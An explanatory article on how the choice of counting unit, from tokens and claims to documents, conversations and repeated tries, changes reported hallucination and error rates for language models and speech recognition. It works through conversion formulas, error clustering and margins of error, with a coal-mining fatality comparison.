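# How the unit of counting changes reported AI error rates and public estimates of risk

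## What an error rate counts

An error rate is the number of errors in some material divided by the number of units in it. The unit may be a word, a sentence, an answer or a patient, and the same errors give a different rate for each. Many published rates are for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Other rates are for speech recognition systems, which turn recordings into text. Both sometimes produce fluent text that the source or the facts do not support. Researchers call this hallucination, or fabrication.

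Reported hallucination rates vary so much that they are hard to use. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries written by language models, cites a review of 30 such studies whose reported rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range surely comes from real differences between models and tasks. But changing only the unit of counting can produce an even wider range from a single piece of text.

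Suppose a language model writes a 400-token summary of a newspaper report about a factory fire. A token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a model produces in one step. The summary has 15 sentences, which contain 40 separate claims that a careful reader could check. One sentence gives the wrong town and the wrong year for the fire, so two claims are false, and the town and year together take up 8 tokens. Everything else is correct.

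| Unit | Number in the summary | Number with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Claim | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Sentence | 15 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Document | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four percentages are correct, and the largest is fifty times the smallest. The developer could advertise 98% accuracy while a critic objected that every summary tested contained a falsehood, and both claims would be based on the same 8 tokens. The 100% looks odd because there is only one document. If 30 of 100 summaries of this length contained 8 wrong tokens each and the rest contained none, the rate would be 30% per document and 0.6% per token, which is still a fiftyfold difference.

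### The units, from token to user

The unit of counting is whatever stands after the word "per". Most of the units fit inside one another.

Tokens are the smallest unit, and they matter mainly to researchers who study where in a text a model goes wrong. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) groups wrong tokens into spans, which are unbroken runs of them, and groups the spans by response. The wrong town and the wrong year in the invented summary would be two spans. Words are the usual unit in speech recognition, where the word error rate compares a transcript with the words spoken.

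A claim is a single checkable statement extracted from a longer text. Claims take more work to count because the text must first be split into them. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a study of language models that pass answers to one another, split 31,608 outputs into 85,022 claims, or about 2.7 per output. It classed 5,540 of the claims (6.5%) as hallucinated and could not verify another 2,189. Counting the unverifiable claims as errors raises the rate to 9.1%.

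A sentence can contain several claims, and it counts as wrong if any of them is false. The closest equivalent in speech recognition is the segment, or utterance, which is a stretch of audio about one sentence long that the system transcribes separately.

Larger units are easier to define, but each one combines more statements. A response is everything a chatbot writes back to one message, and a document is a complete text, such as a summary, a news article or a doctor's note on a visit. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, reviewers checked 432 responses about heart failure and found a hallucination in 40 of them, or 9.3%. A response with one false statement counts the same in that rate as a response with six.

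A conversation is the whole series of messages and responses between a person and a system. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports hallucinations in 251 of 800 responses (31.4%) and, when the same real chats are counted by conversation, in 163 of 400 (40.8%). These rates don't show how often current models hallucinate, but the gap between them comes only from the unit of counting. Wrong responses often occurred in the same conversation, which statisticians call clustering, and the gap would be wider if they had done so less often.

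The last unit is the user. One person may have a single conversation in a year and another may have a thousand, so an error rate per user means little without the exposure, meaning how much people use the system over a stated period.

### Four choices behind a rate

Anyone who produces an error rate must decide what counts as an error, how severe it must be to count, what to divide the count by, and which cases to test. Any of these decisions can change the result greatly, and publications do not always state all four.

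Changing the definition of an error can nearly double a rate, even when the denominator stays the same. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, two raters checked 300 medical references generated by three language models. They found some inaccuracy in 165 of them, which gives the study's hallucination rate of 55.0%. Only 85 of the 300 (28.3%) pointed to papers that do not exist, which is probably what most readers would take a hallucinated reference to be.

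Definitions that a computer can apply automatically can be too broad. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), a study of speech recognition, used a rule that flags a transcript if, among other triggers, none of its four-word sequences occurs in what the speaker said. A check showed that the rule covered far more than hallucination in the strict sense. The study therefore called its figure the "divergence rate", though a headline could easily report it as a hallucination rate.

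An overall error rate doesn't measure severity, since a misspelled street name and a wrong drug dose both count as errors. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 assign billing codes to reports of brain tumor operations. They separated "vital" mistakes, which concern the main procedure or the surgical approach and could lead the insurers' reviewers to reject the coding, from "nonvital" ones, which might only cost the hospital some revenue. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers 100 hospital visits and two early models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. It reports hallucinations and omissions, but a low average potential for harm per error. A rate that counted only dangerous errors in those summaries would presumably be much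 lower than a rate for all errors.

Even a careful study can leave the denominator unclear. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns nurses' dictation into structured notes. Their abstract gives a hallucination rate of 2.51% without naming the unit. According to the methods section, evaluators split each note into claims and checked each claim, but a footnote to the results defines the rate as a share of tokens. Either way, the rate is an average over 327 notes, 7.95% of which had at least one hallucination. A reader who saw only the abstract might well think that one note in 40 was affected, when the figure was about one in 13.

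In the same study, the researchers also gave the language model transcripts typed by humans instead of transcripts from the speech recognizer. With human transcripts, the average rate was slightly lower (2.35%) but the share of affected notes was slightly higher (8.56%), so which input looks better depends on the unit. These differences are well within the margin of error and are not reliable evidence about the two inputs. The two measures moved in opposite directions because machine transcripts led to fewer affected notes, but about 32% of the content in an affected note lacked support, compared with about 27% with human transcripts.

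### A wrong unit and an unrepresentative sample

The remaining choice, which cases to test, is easy to confuse with the choice of unit. The sampling frame is the set of cases from which testers draw, such as a company's ordinary traffic or a collection of deliberately hard questions. *HALAS* (2026) is a dataset of difficult audio transcribed by several speech recognition systems. Human annotators found hallucinations in 21.4% to 43.8% of utterances, depending on the system. The utterance is a sound unit, but these rates are high at least partly because the audio is hard, so they don't show how often the systems hallucinate in ordinary dictation.

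The choice of written questions also changes the error rate. TruthfulQA's designers wrote misleading questions to draw out confident errors. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, it produced a larger share of unsupported claims than TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, though the researchers counted claims in both. Rates also vary by topic in real chats. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, the hallucination rate reached 60% both for math and number problems and for questions about dates and calendars, roughly double the overall rate. A service that mostly handles schedules would therefore have a different error rate from one that mostly drafts letters, even with the same model and the same unit.

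People confuse a wrong unit with an unrepresentative sampling frame because both lead to the complaint that a number is misleading, but the two problems need different remedies. If the unit is wrong for the purpose, somebody can recount the same outputs, which is how the invented summary's error rate went from 2% to 100%. Recounting won't fix an unrepresentative sampling frame, so the testers have to collect other cases. A single figure can have both problems. A rate per token on trick questions may well be lower than a rate per response on everyday ones, and comparing the two would tell a reader almost nothing about the model or the questions.

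### Hallucination and omission

The four percentages for the invented summary don't measure omissions. Suppose the newspaper report contained 50 facts that a good summary should include, and the model left out 10 of them, including the number of dead. The omission rate would be 20%, but the hallucination rates would not change. The denominator of the omission rate comes from the source, while the denominators in the table all come from the summary.

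*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of the instructions that patients take home from hospital, defines both omissions and hallucinations. An omission is the absence of important clinical information that was in the reference text and was needed for safe and effective care. A hallucination is the addition of clinical information that the reference text neither contained nor implied. Clinicians may disagree about what counts as an omission because they must judge what care requires. The researchers declined to estimate how common either error was because they found possible errors hard to label reliably.

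A model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less, so a low rate is not always a good sign. A one-sentence summary that only named the town correctly would score 0% by every unit in the table, but it would be useless. The two rates can't be added together, because 5% of the summary's claims and 20% of the source's facts are shares of different things. The raw counts can be added, giving 12 errors in one document, but that total gives a wrong year the same weight as a missing death toll.

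### Whether there is an error, and how many

There are two natural ways to report errors when a unit is large enough to contain several. The at-least-one rate is the share of these units that contain one or more errors. The mean count is the average number of errors per unit. For the invented summary, the at-least-one rate is 100% and the mean count is 2 false claims per document.

A change to a system can lower the mean count of errors without lowering the at-least-one rate. Lehmann and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same 100 operation reports several times, once with no extra material and once with the official catalogue of billing codes attached. The share of reports containing a hallucinated code was 37% without the catalogue and 38% with it, so the at-least-one rate did not improve. But the total number of hallucinations dropped from 105 to 51, which lowered the mean count from 1.05 per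 report to 0.51. A hospital that sends every faulty report back for recoding would see no benefit, but a clerk who corrects codes one at a time would have about half as many to correct.

The ranking of the kinds of hallucination also changes with the unit of counting. Averaged over all five versions of the test, GPT-5 misapplied at least one real code in 13% of reports and made up at least one nonexistent code in 6.2%. Counted individually, however, made-up codes were more common, at 18.8 per 100 reports compared with 15.6 misapplied codes, because there was an average of about three per affected report. An at-least-one rate therefore cannot be converted to a mean count, or the reverse, without some knowledge of how the errors cluster.

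### Deaths in American coal mines

Disputes about denominators are older than AI, and one about industrial accidents has unusually good records. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less risky in accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally riskier in deaths per employee. The psychologist Paul Slovic gives this example in *The Psychology of risk*, citing a 1982 work by Crouch and Wilson. He gives no figures, but the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) publishes the number of deaths and miners in *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration publishes the output in *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*.

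| | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 |
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 |
| Coal, million short tons | 560.4 | 612.7 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 |

On these figures the risk per ton fell by 63% and the risk per miner rose by 35%, which is more than a marginal rise. But single years are noisy, and 1951 had 1.78 deaths per 1,000 miners, almost exactly the 1970 level. Three-year averages, which can be calculated using the yearly output in *Coal Production, 1949-2007*, are more reliable. From 1949–1951 to 1969–1971, deaths per million tons fell from 1.24 to 0.37, while deaths per 1,000 miners rose from 1.43 to 1.53, which supports Slovic's "marginally".

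Both ratios are true because output per miner rose from about 1,160 tons in 1950 to about 4,240 in 1970, or some 3.7 times as much. Far fewer miners died per ton, but each miner dug so many more tons that the risk to each miner did not fall. Similarly, a chatbot whose answers grow longer can make fewer errors per claim but more errors per answer.

In *The Risk Game*, Slovic lists nine ways to express the risk of death from a hazard, including deaths per facility, per ton of chemical produced and per million dollars of product. Some pairs of risk figures state the same fact in different words. If 68% of patients survive an operation, 32% die, even if people react differently to the two figures. But deaths per ton of coal and deaths per miner measure different things, and converting one to the other requires knowing how much coal a miner produces. Slovic considers deaths per million tons the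 more appropriate measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, while deaths per thousand employees may be more relevant to a labor leader. Neither ratio accounts for the hours miners worked, so deaths per hour worked could give a third answer.

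## Converting a rate from one unit to another

Multiplying the error rate per sentence by the number of sentences per document gives the mean number of wrong sentences per document. If 1.5% of a system's sentences are wrong and each document has 30 sentences, the average document contains 30 × 1.5% = 0.45 wrong sentences, however the errors are distributed. The share of documents with at least one wrong sentence is harder to work out because it depends on that distribution. A hundred such documents contain 45 wrong sentences, which could be in 45 different documents or in only two.

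### If errors are independent

The usual starting assumption is independence, which means that an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Call the share of wrong sentences p and the number of sentences in a document n. Each sentence is right with probability 1 − p, so two sentences are both right with probability (1 − p)², and all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The remaining documents contain at least one error:

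at-least-one rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The same formula takes tokens to sentences, claims to answers or conversations to users.

| Error rate per small unit (p) | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% | over 99.999% |

When n times p is small, the converted rate is close to n times p. For example, 30 units at 0.1% give 3.0%. As n times p grows, the rate levels off towards 100% and differences between systems disappear. At 1,000 units, systems with error rates of 1% and 5% both fail practically every time, although the second makes five times as many errors.

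The same formula can convert a document error rate into a sentence error rate. If 30% of 30-sentence documents contain at least one error, and errors occur independently across sentences, then about 1.2% of the sentences are wrong (1 − 0.7^(1/30)).

### How far clustering can move the answer

For the system with 1.5% wrong sentences and 30 sentences per document, the formula gives an at-least-one rate of 36.5%. But errors in real text often cluster. A model that misreads a date may repeat the wrong date in the next two sentences. If errors always came in such groups of three, a document would consist of ten blocks, each with a 1.5% chance of being entirely wrong. The at-least-one rate would then be 1 − 0.985^10, or 14%. The sentence error rate would be the same, but fewer than half as many documents would contain an error.

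The at-least-one rate has limits that hold however the errors cluster. It is highest when no two errors share a document, which gives 30 × 1.5% = 45%. It is lowest, at 1.5%, when the errors fill whole documents and the rest have none. In general, if every document has n sentences and the sentence error rate is p, the at-least-one rate lies between p and n times p (or 100%, if n times p is larger than that). The sentence error rate alone therefore gives the document error rate only to within a factor of 30. The rate can exceed the 36.5% that independence gives if errors are spread more evenly across documents than chance would produce, though that is probably rare in text.

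In the real chats studied in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, 31.4% of responses and 41% of conversations contained hallucinations. With an average of two responses per conversation, the conversation rate could have ranged from 31% to 63%, and would have been about 53% if hallucinations occurred independently across responses.

### The beta-binomial model

A single number for how strongly errors cluster within documents narrows the range. The standard way to get this number is to assume that each document has its own error rate and that its sentences go wrong independently at that rate. A summary of a badly scanned report might have a high rate, and a summary of a clear one a low rate. The beta-binomial model assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average error rate is p =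 a/(a + b). The correlation between errors in two sentences of the same document is r = 1/(a + b + 1), where 0 means independence and 1 means that every document is either wholly right or wholly wrong.

A document of n sentences is free of errors with a probability equal to the product of (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to n − 1. With p = 1.5% and n = 30, the at-least-one rate falls quickly as r rises:

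| Correlation r | At-least-one rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% |
| 0.01 | 32.8% |
| 0.05 | 24.1% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% |
| 0.3 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% |

A correlation of 0.1 halves the number of faulty documents, even though it would be hard to see on a plot of the data. Actual correlations can be much higher. If every conversation in the study of real chats had exactly two responses, the correlation between the two responses was about 0.56.

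The beta curve is an assumption, so two sets of documents with the same p and r can still have different at-least-one rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found the curve too rigid to fit how success rates vary between problems and added a third parameter. Counting the faulty documents is better when they are available. The model is for readers who have only a published rate and a rough idea of the clustering.

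### Do small token error rates doom long outputs?

The best-known use of the independence formula in AI is an argument by Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist. In the 2024 Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. On a slide, LeCun called language models "doomed" and said the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign. If e is 1%, half of all answers go wrong by the 69th token, and only about one 1,000-token answer in 23,000 is correct.

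Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three premises: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and by September 2025 his slide included the assumption (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*).

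The formula also has a problem of units, separate from its premises. In the formula, e counts only the tokens that make the whole answer wrong, as a share of all tokens. A clumsy synonym is a poor token, but the answer can still be correct, so dividing the number of poor tokens by the total number of tokens does not give e.

#### A constant error rate

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few tokens matter. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. They propose a model with one error rate for these key tokens and a much lower one for the rest. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the others are never wrong, the answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate.

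But the improvement in this example comes from the lower average error rate of 0.09% per token, and concentrating the errors on fewer tokens doesn't help by itself. If the average stays at 1% and all the errors fall on the 90 key tokens, each of those has an 11% error rate, and the whole answer is correct only 0.0025% of the time, slightly worse than if the errors were spread evenly. The argument therefore depends on Arbuzov and colleagues' claim that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. That may well be true, but they describe their model as a synthesis and did not fit it to data.

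Other evidence suggests that error rates can rise with length. One hypothesis in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) for why longer answers are less factual is that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to draw on less reliable knowledge. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the very simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best model answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 steps. The error rate per step rose as the task went on.

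Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran a more direct test with chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Zhao also compared the halves of the longer task. If the error rate were constant, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right would be the square of the share that got the first 24 right. The actual share was 49.5 percentage points lower. A second small model had a smaller shortfall, 13 points, on a 96-step task. Much of the drop in accuracy on the early steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so it may not occur in tasks that reveal their material gradually. It also may not occur in larger models.

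On realistic tasks, the direction is less clear. METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with software tools.) *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explained the results by a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time. On that theory, an agent should reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In METR's data, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), those tasks had to be a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton pointed to a risk that falls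 during a task.

Zhao shows that the success curves can't establish that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half 1%. The average risk falls from 5.5% in the first minute to about 1.5% in the 30th, because almost all the attempts that haven't yet failed are at the easier tasks. The risk within each task stays the same. Failures cluster in the harder tasks, just as errors cluster in some documents.

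#### Independence and recovery

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether one error leads to others by inserting mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the model was at step 100. Models that reason in writing before answering did not have this weakness. In models that have it, errors cluster after the first one, which raises the average number of errors per run but not the share of runs with at least one error. The formula would predict too few flawless runs if given these models' average error rate per step, because that average includes errors made after a run had already failed.

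Recovery makes more difference than either of the other premises. Miranda proposes an alternative model in which a system that has gone off track has some chance of returning at each step. If it goes wrong with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 20%, it is on track about 95% of the time, however long the task is. The formula without recovery would give practically zero for a long task. But the two results measure different things. In the model with recovery, about 95% of long runs end correctly, yet nearly all of them contain an error at some point, so the at-least-one rate is close to 100%. Only the share of runs that end correctly matters for a computer program that passes its tests in the end, while the at-least-one rate matters for an agent that sends a wrong payment and then notices.

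*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that 69.5% of runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task, so about 30% did. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, a sample that excludes successful recoveries by definition. Something flagged a problem in 31% of these runs, but no response removed it.

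The unit also affects which kind of mistake appears most common. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the first mistake in a run was faulty reasoning or planning 46% of the time and a faulty action 24% of the time. Among all 6,967 mistakes, faulty actions were more common, at 45%, compared with 35% for reasoning and planning. A developer who counted every mistake would probably start by fixing the actions, even though many of them went wrong because of an earlier bad plan.

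Long outputs can succeed in practice. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, with reasoning, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of their task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps without an error, by generating several answers at each step and choosing one by vote. At a constant error rate, even a 50% chance of completing a million steps without an error requires fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps. LeCun could reply that a voting system is a redesign, and perhaps it is, but it uses the same kind of language model.

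The formula can also be a reason for optimism, since it implies that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task that a system completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right. The formula is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows only a system's error rate per step, but evidence from small models suggests that it can be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic.

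### Any of k tries and all of k tries

A larger unit can also consist of repeated attempts at one task. Researchers often let a model try a problem k times. They write pass@k for the probability that at least one try succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all of them do. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k is s^k. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test each answer and keep a good one. A company that lets a model handle invoices unsupervised needs something closer to pass^k.

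As the number of tries (k) grows, the share of problems a model solves at least once rises and the share it solves every time falls. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on Chinese chess positions, with three tries at each. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of single tries. It solved 38.7% of the positions at least once and 5.9% all three times. If every try had an independent 22.1% chance of success, those figures would have been about 53% and 1%. Successes therefore cluster on particular positions, just as errors cluster in particular documents, and this makes retries less useful and success more repeatable than they would be if tries were independent.

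Two models with the same success rate on single tries can rank in either order, depending on whether a position counts as a success when any of three tries succeeds or only when all three do. Seed 2.0 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each succeeded in 0.8% of single tries. Seed led by 2.5% to 0.8% when one success in three was enough, but Mistral led by 0.8% to zero when all three tries had to succeed. These percentages represent only a few positions, so they are weak evidence of which model is better at chess.

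At the other end of the scale, models nearly always get the task right. By November 2026, models had contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, but they could still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) make this contrast in *Humanity's First Exam* and set out to measure it. Their test has 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families. Each family has one original question and three close variants, for example with different names or a different layout.

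The researchers ran every prompt six times on each model and used the results to estimate how often four tries would all succeed. If a model gets a prompt right five times out of six, its single-try score is 83%. Of the 15 ways to choose four of those six tries, only five leave out the failure, so its all-of-four score is 33%. Its any-of-four score is 100%. The strictest measure requires four correct tries on each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 in all.

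| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 tries | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 100% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try and average 86% when all 16 tries must succeed. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points to 29.4. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol swap ranks, although the difference between them is well within the margin of error on both measures.

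The five models' average of 86% is clearly below 97%, but it is far above the 60% or so they would average if the 16 tries were independent. Gemini 4 Carbon gets all four tries at one prompt right 93.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% under independence, so its failures tend to recur on the same prompts. Its failures cluster much less across the prompts of a family. Its family score is 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if the four prompts were independent of one another. Failing one question is therefore only a weak sign that a model will fail a close variant of it, which is odd if these failures reflect missing skills.

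Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, so the scores don't show how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Individually, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but all four people who tried a question got it right in 63% of cases. Because the 63% figure compares different people, it doesn't show how consistently one person would answer the same question four times.

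### How much evidence a count contains

Clustering affects the margin of error as well as the conversion. Suppose testers check 3,000 sentences and find 45 wrong, or 1.5%. If the sentences were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points either way. But the sentences come from 100 documents of 30 sentences each, and another sentence from a document where testers have already found an error adds less information than a sentence from a new document.

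The correction is easy to derive. Let v be the variance of a single sentence's result, counted as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The variance of the total for m independent sentences is m times v. If each pair of sentences in a document has correlation r, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds r times v, and the total becomes mv × (1 + (m − 1)r). Statisticians call the last factor the design effect:

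design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 30 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 3,000 sentences are equivalent to about 3,000 ÷ 3.9, or 770, independent ones, and the margin of error roughly doubles, to 0.9 points. Adding more documents reduces the margin more than lengthening the existing ones. Another 100 documents of the same length would bring the total to the equivalent of about 1,540 independent sentences, while doubling the length of the existing documents would bring it only to 870.

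Published evaluations often ignore the correlation between questions in the same cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this correlation from the data instead of assuming a value. The method starts with the ordinary variance of the average score. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. It then adds up these products, divides the sum by the square of the total number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance. Pairs that tend to be right or wrong together increase the final variance.

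Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied the method to the company's models on three standard tests. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test; 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in several languages; and 3.05 times on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Squaring that last ratio gives the design effect, about 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. A one-point lead on DROP that looks solid with ordinary error bars might be well within the noise with clustered ones.

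#### When the count is zero

If testers find no errors in n independent units, the true error rate may still be above zero, but its 95% upper limit is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It works because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n units is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 3,000 sentences without an error, the limit is about 0.1%.

That limit again assumes that errors are independent. With a design effect of 3.9 it would be about 0.4%, but testers who have found no errors can't estimate the correlation between errors, so they would have to take that correlation, r, from another study. Counting documents is safer, because a hundred documents without an error give an upper limit of 3% of documents, however errors cluster within them. The rule is inaccurate for very small samples, where the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If someone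 tests a transcription system on two recordings and finds no errors, the upper limit is 78% of recordings.

The perfect scores in *Humanity's First Exam* have the same kind of limit. Most models solved all 136 families at least once, which Kelly and colleagues report as 100% with a lower bound of 97.3%. The rule of three gives a slightly higher bound of 97.8% because it puts the whole 5% error probability in one tail.

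### Pooled rates and averaged rates

The examples so far have used documents of equal length. When lengths vary, "1.5% of sentences" could be either a pooled rate or an averaged rate. A pooled rate is the number of wrong sentences divided by the total number of sentences, so longer documents count for more. An averaged rate is the mean of the documents' error rates, so every document counts equally.

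Suppose a system writes 90 short notes of 10 sentences each, with one wrong sentence per note, and 10 long reports of 200 sentences each, with two wrong sentences per report. The pooled rate is 110 wrong sentences out of 2,900, or 3.8%. The averaged rate is 9.1%, because most of the documents are short notes with a 10% error rate. The pooled rate is more useful for estimating how many corrections an editor will make per page. The averaged rate is the share of sentences a reader can expect to be wrong in a document picked at random.

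The gap between the pooled error rate and the average of the documents' error rates equals the covariance of length and error rate divided by the average length, so it is zero if long documents have neither higher nor lower error rates than short ones. *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, reports both versions of accuracy for its human volunteers, who gave 1,500 answers in eight categories. Pooled accuracy was 85.27%, and the average of the eight categories was 84.82%. Accuracy differed by more than ten points between some categories, but the categories were similar enough in size that the two figures were close.

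The at-least-one rate, which is the share of documents containing an error, can never be lower than the averaged rate, but it can be lower than the pooled rate. If one report of 1,000 sentences has an error in every sentence and 99 notes of 10 sentences each have none, the pooled rate is about 50%, but only 1% of the documents contain an error.

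## Words, segments and recordings in speech recognition

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. A tester lines up the system's transcript with a correct one and counts the changes that separate them. Each change is a substitution (S), meaning a wrong word in place of the right one; a deletion (D), meaning a missing word; or an insertion (I), meaning a word that nobody said. The tester then divides the total by the number of words spoken (N):

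word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

In one example from *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in 2022, on a recording of someone saying "pick the bread and peanut butter".

| Spoken | pick | the | bread | and | peanut | butter | (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | take | the | bread | and | add | butter | nine more words |
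| Error | substitution | none | none | none | substitution | none | nine insertions |

The nine extra words were "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Two substitutions and nine insertions make 11 errors in a six-word line, so the word error rate is 183%. In a second run of the same recording, Whisper added 15 words instead of nine, which raises the rate to 283%.

The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add any number of words, while the denominator includes only the words spoken. An empty transcript would have scored exactly 100%, a lower error rate than Whisper's, although Whisper got four of the six words right.

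The word error rate can also exceed 100% for a whole test set. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, added noises before and after short recordings of speech and ran the results through Whisper. The word error rate was 104.8%, although their software detected hallucinations in only 21.3% of the files. Most of those files contained loops, in which Whisper keeps repeating a phrase and adds insertions each time.

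### How a low word error rate can hide invented sentences

The opposite problem is more common. If invented sentences are rare, they barely affect an average taken over every word. The recordings that Koenecke and colleagues used contain roughly 189,000 spoken words, and an average run of Whisper produced 156 transcripts with hallucinations. If each hallucination added ten words, together they would raise the word error rate by 0.8 percentage points. A buyer comparing a system at 7.8% with one at 7.0% could not tell from those rates that the difference consisted of invented sentences.

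The word error rate also gives every wrong word the same weight. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, point out that writing "skip the medication" for "take the medication" counts as one word error. Two of their constructed examples score 120%. In one, "They joined us for dinner" becomes "They came over to eat with us", which means much the same. In the other, a sentence about a woman fixing her glasses ends with "with dragon spark".

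Koudounas and colleagues propose separate scores for invented words, similar-sounding words, grammar and meaning. They found that these scores follow the word error rate closely when it is low, but much less closely as it rises. Some of that agreement is built in, because their score for invented words is a weighted sum of insertions, substitutions and deletions, the same errors that the word error rate counts. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) reports a Hallucination Error Rate alongside the word error rate, after finding that the word error rate can hide significant hallucinations.

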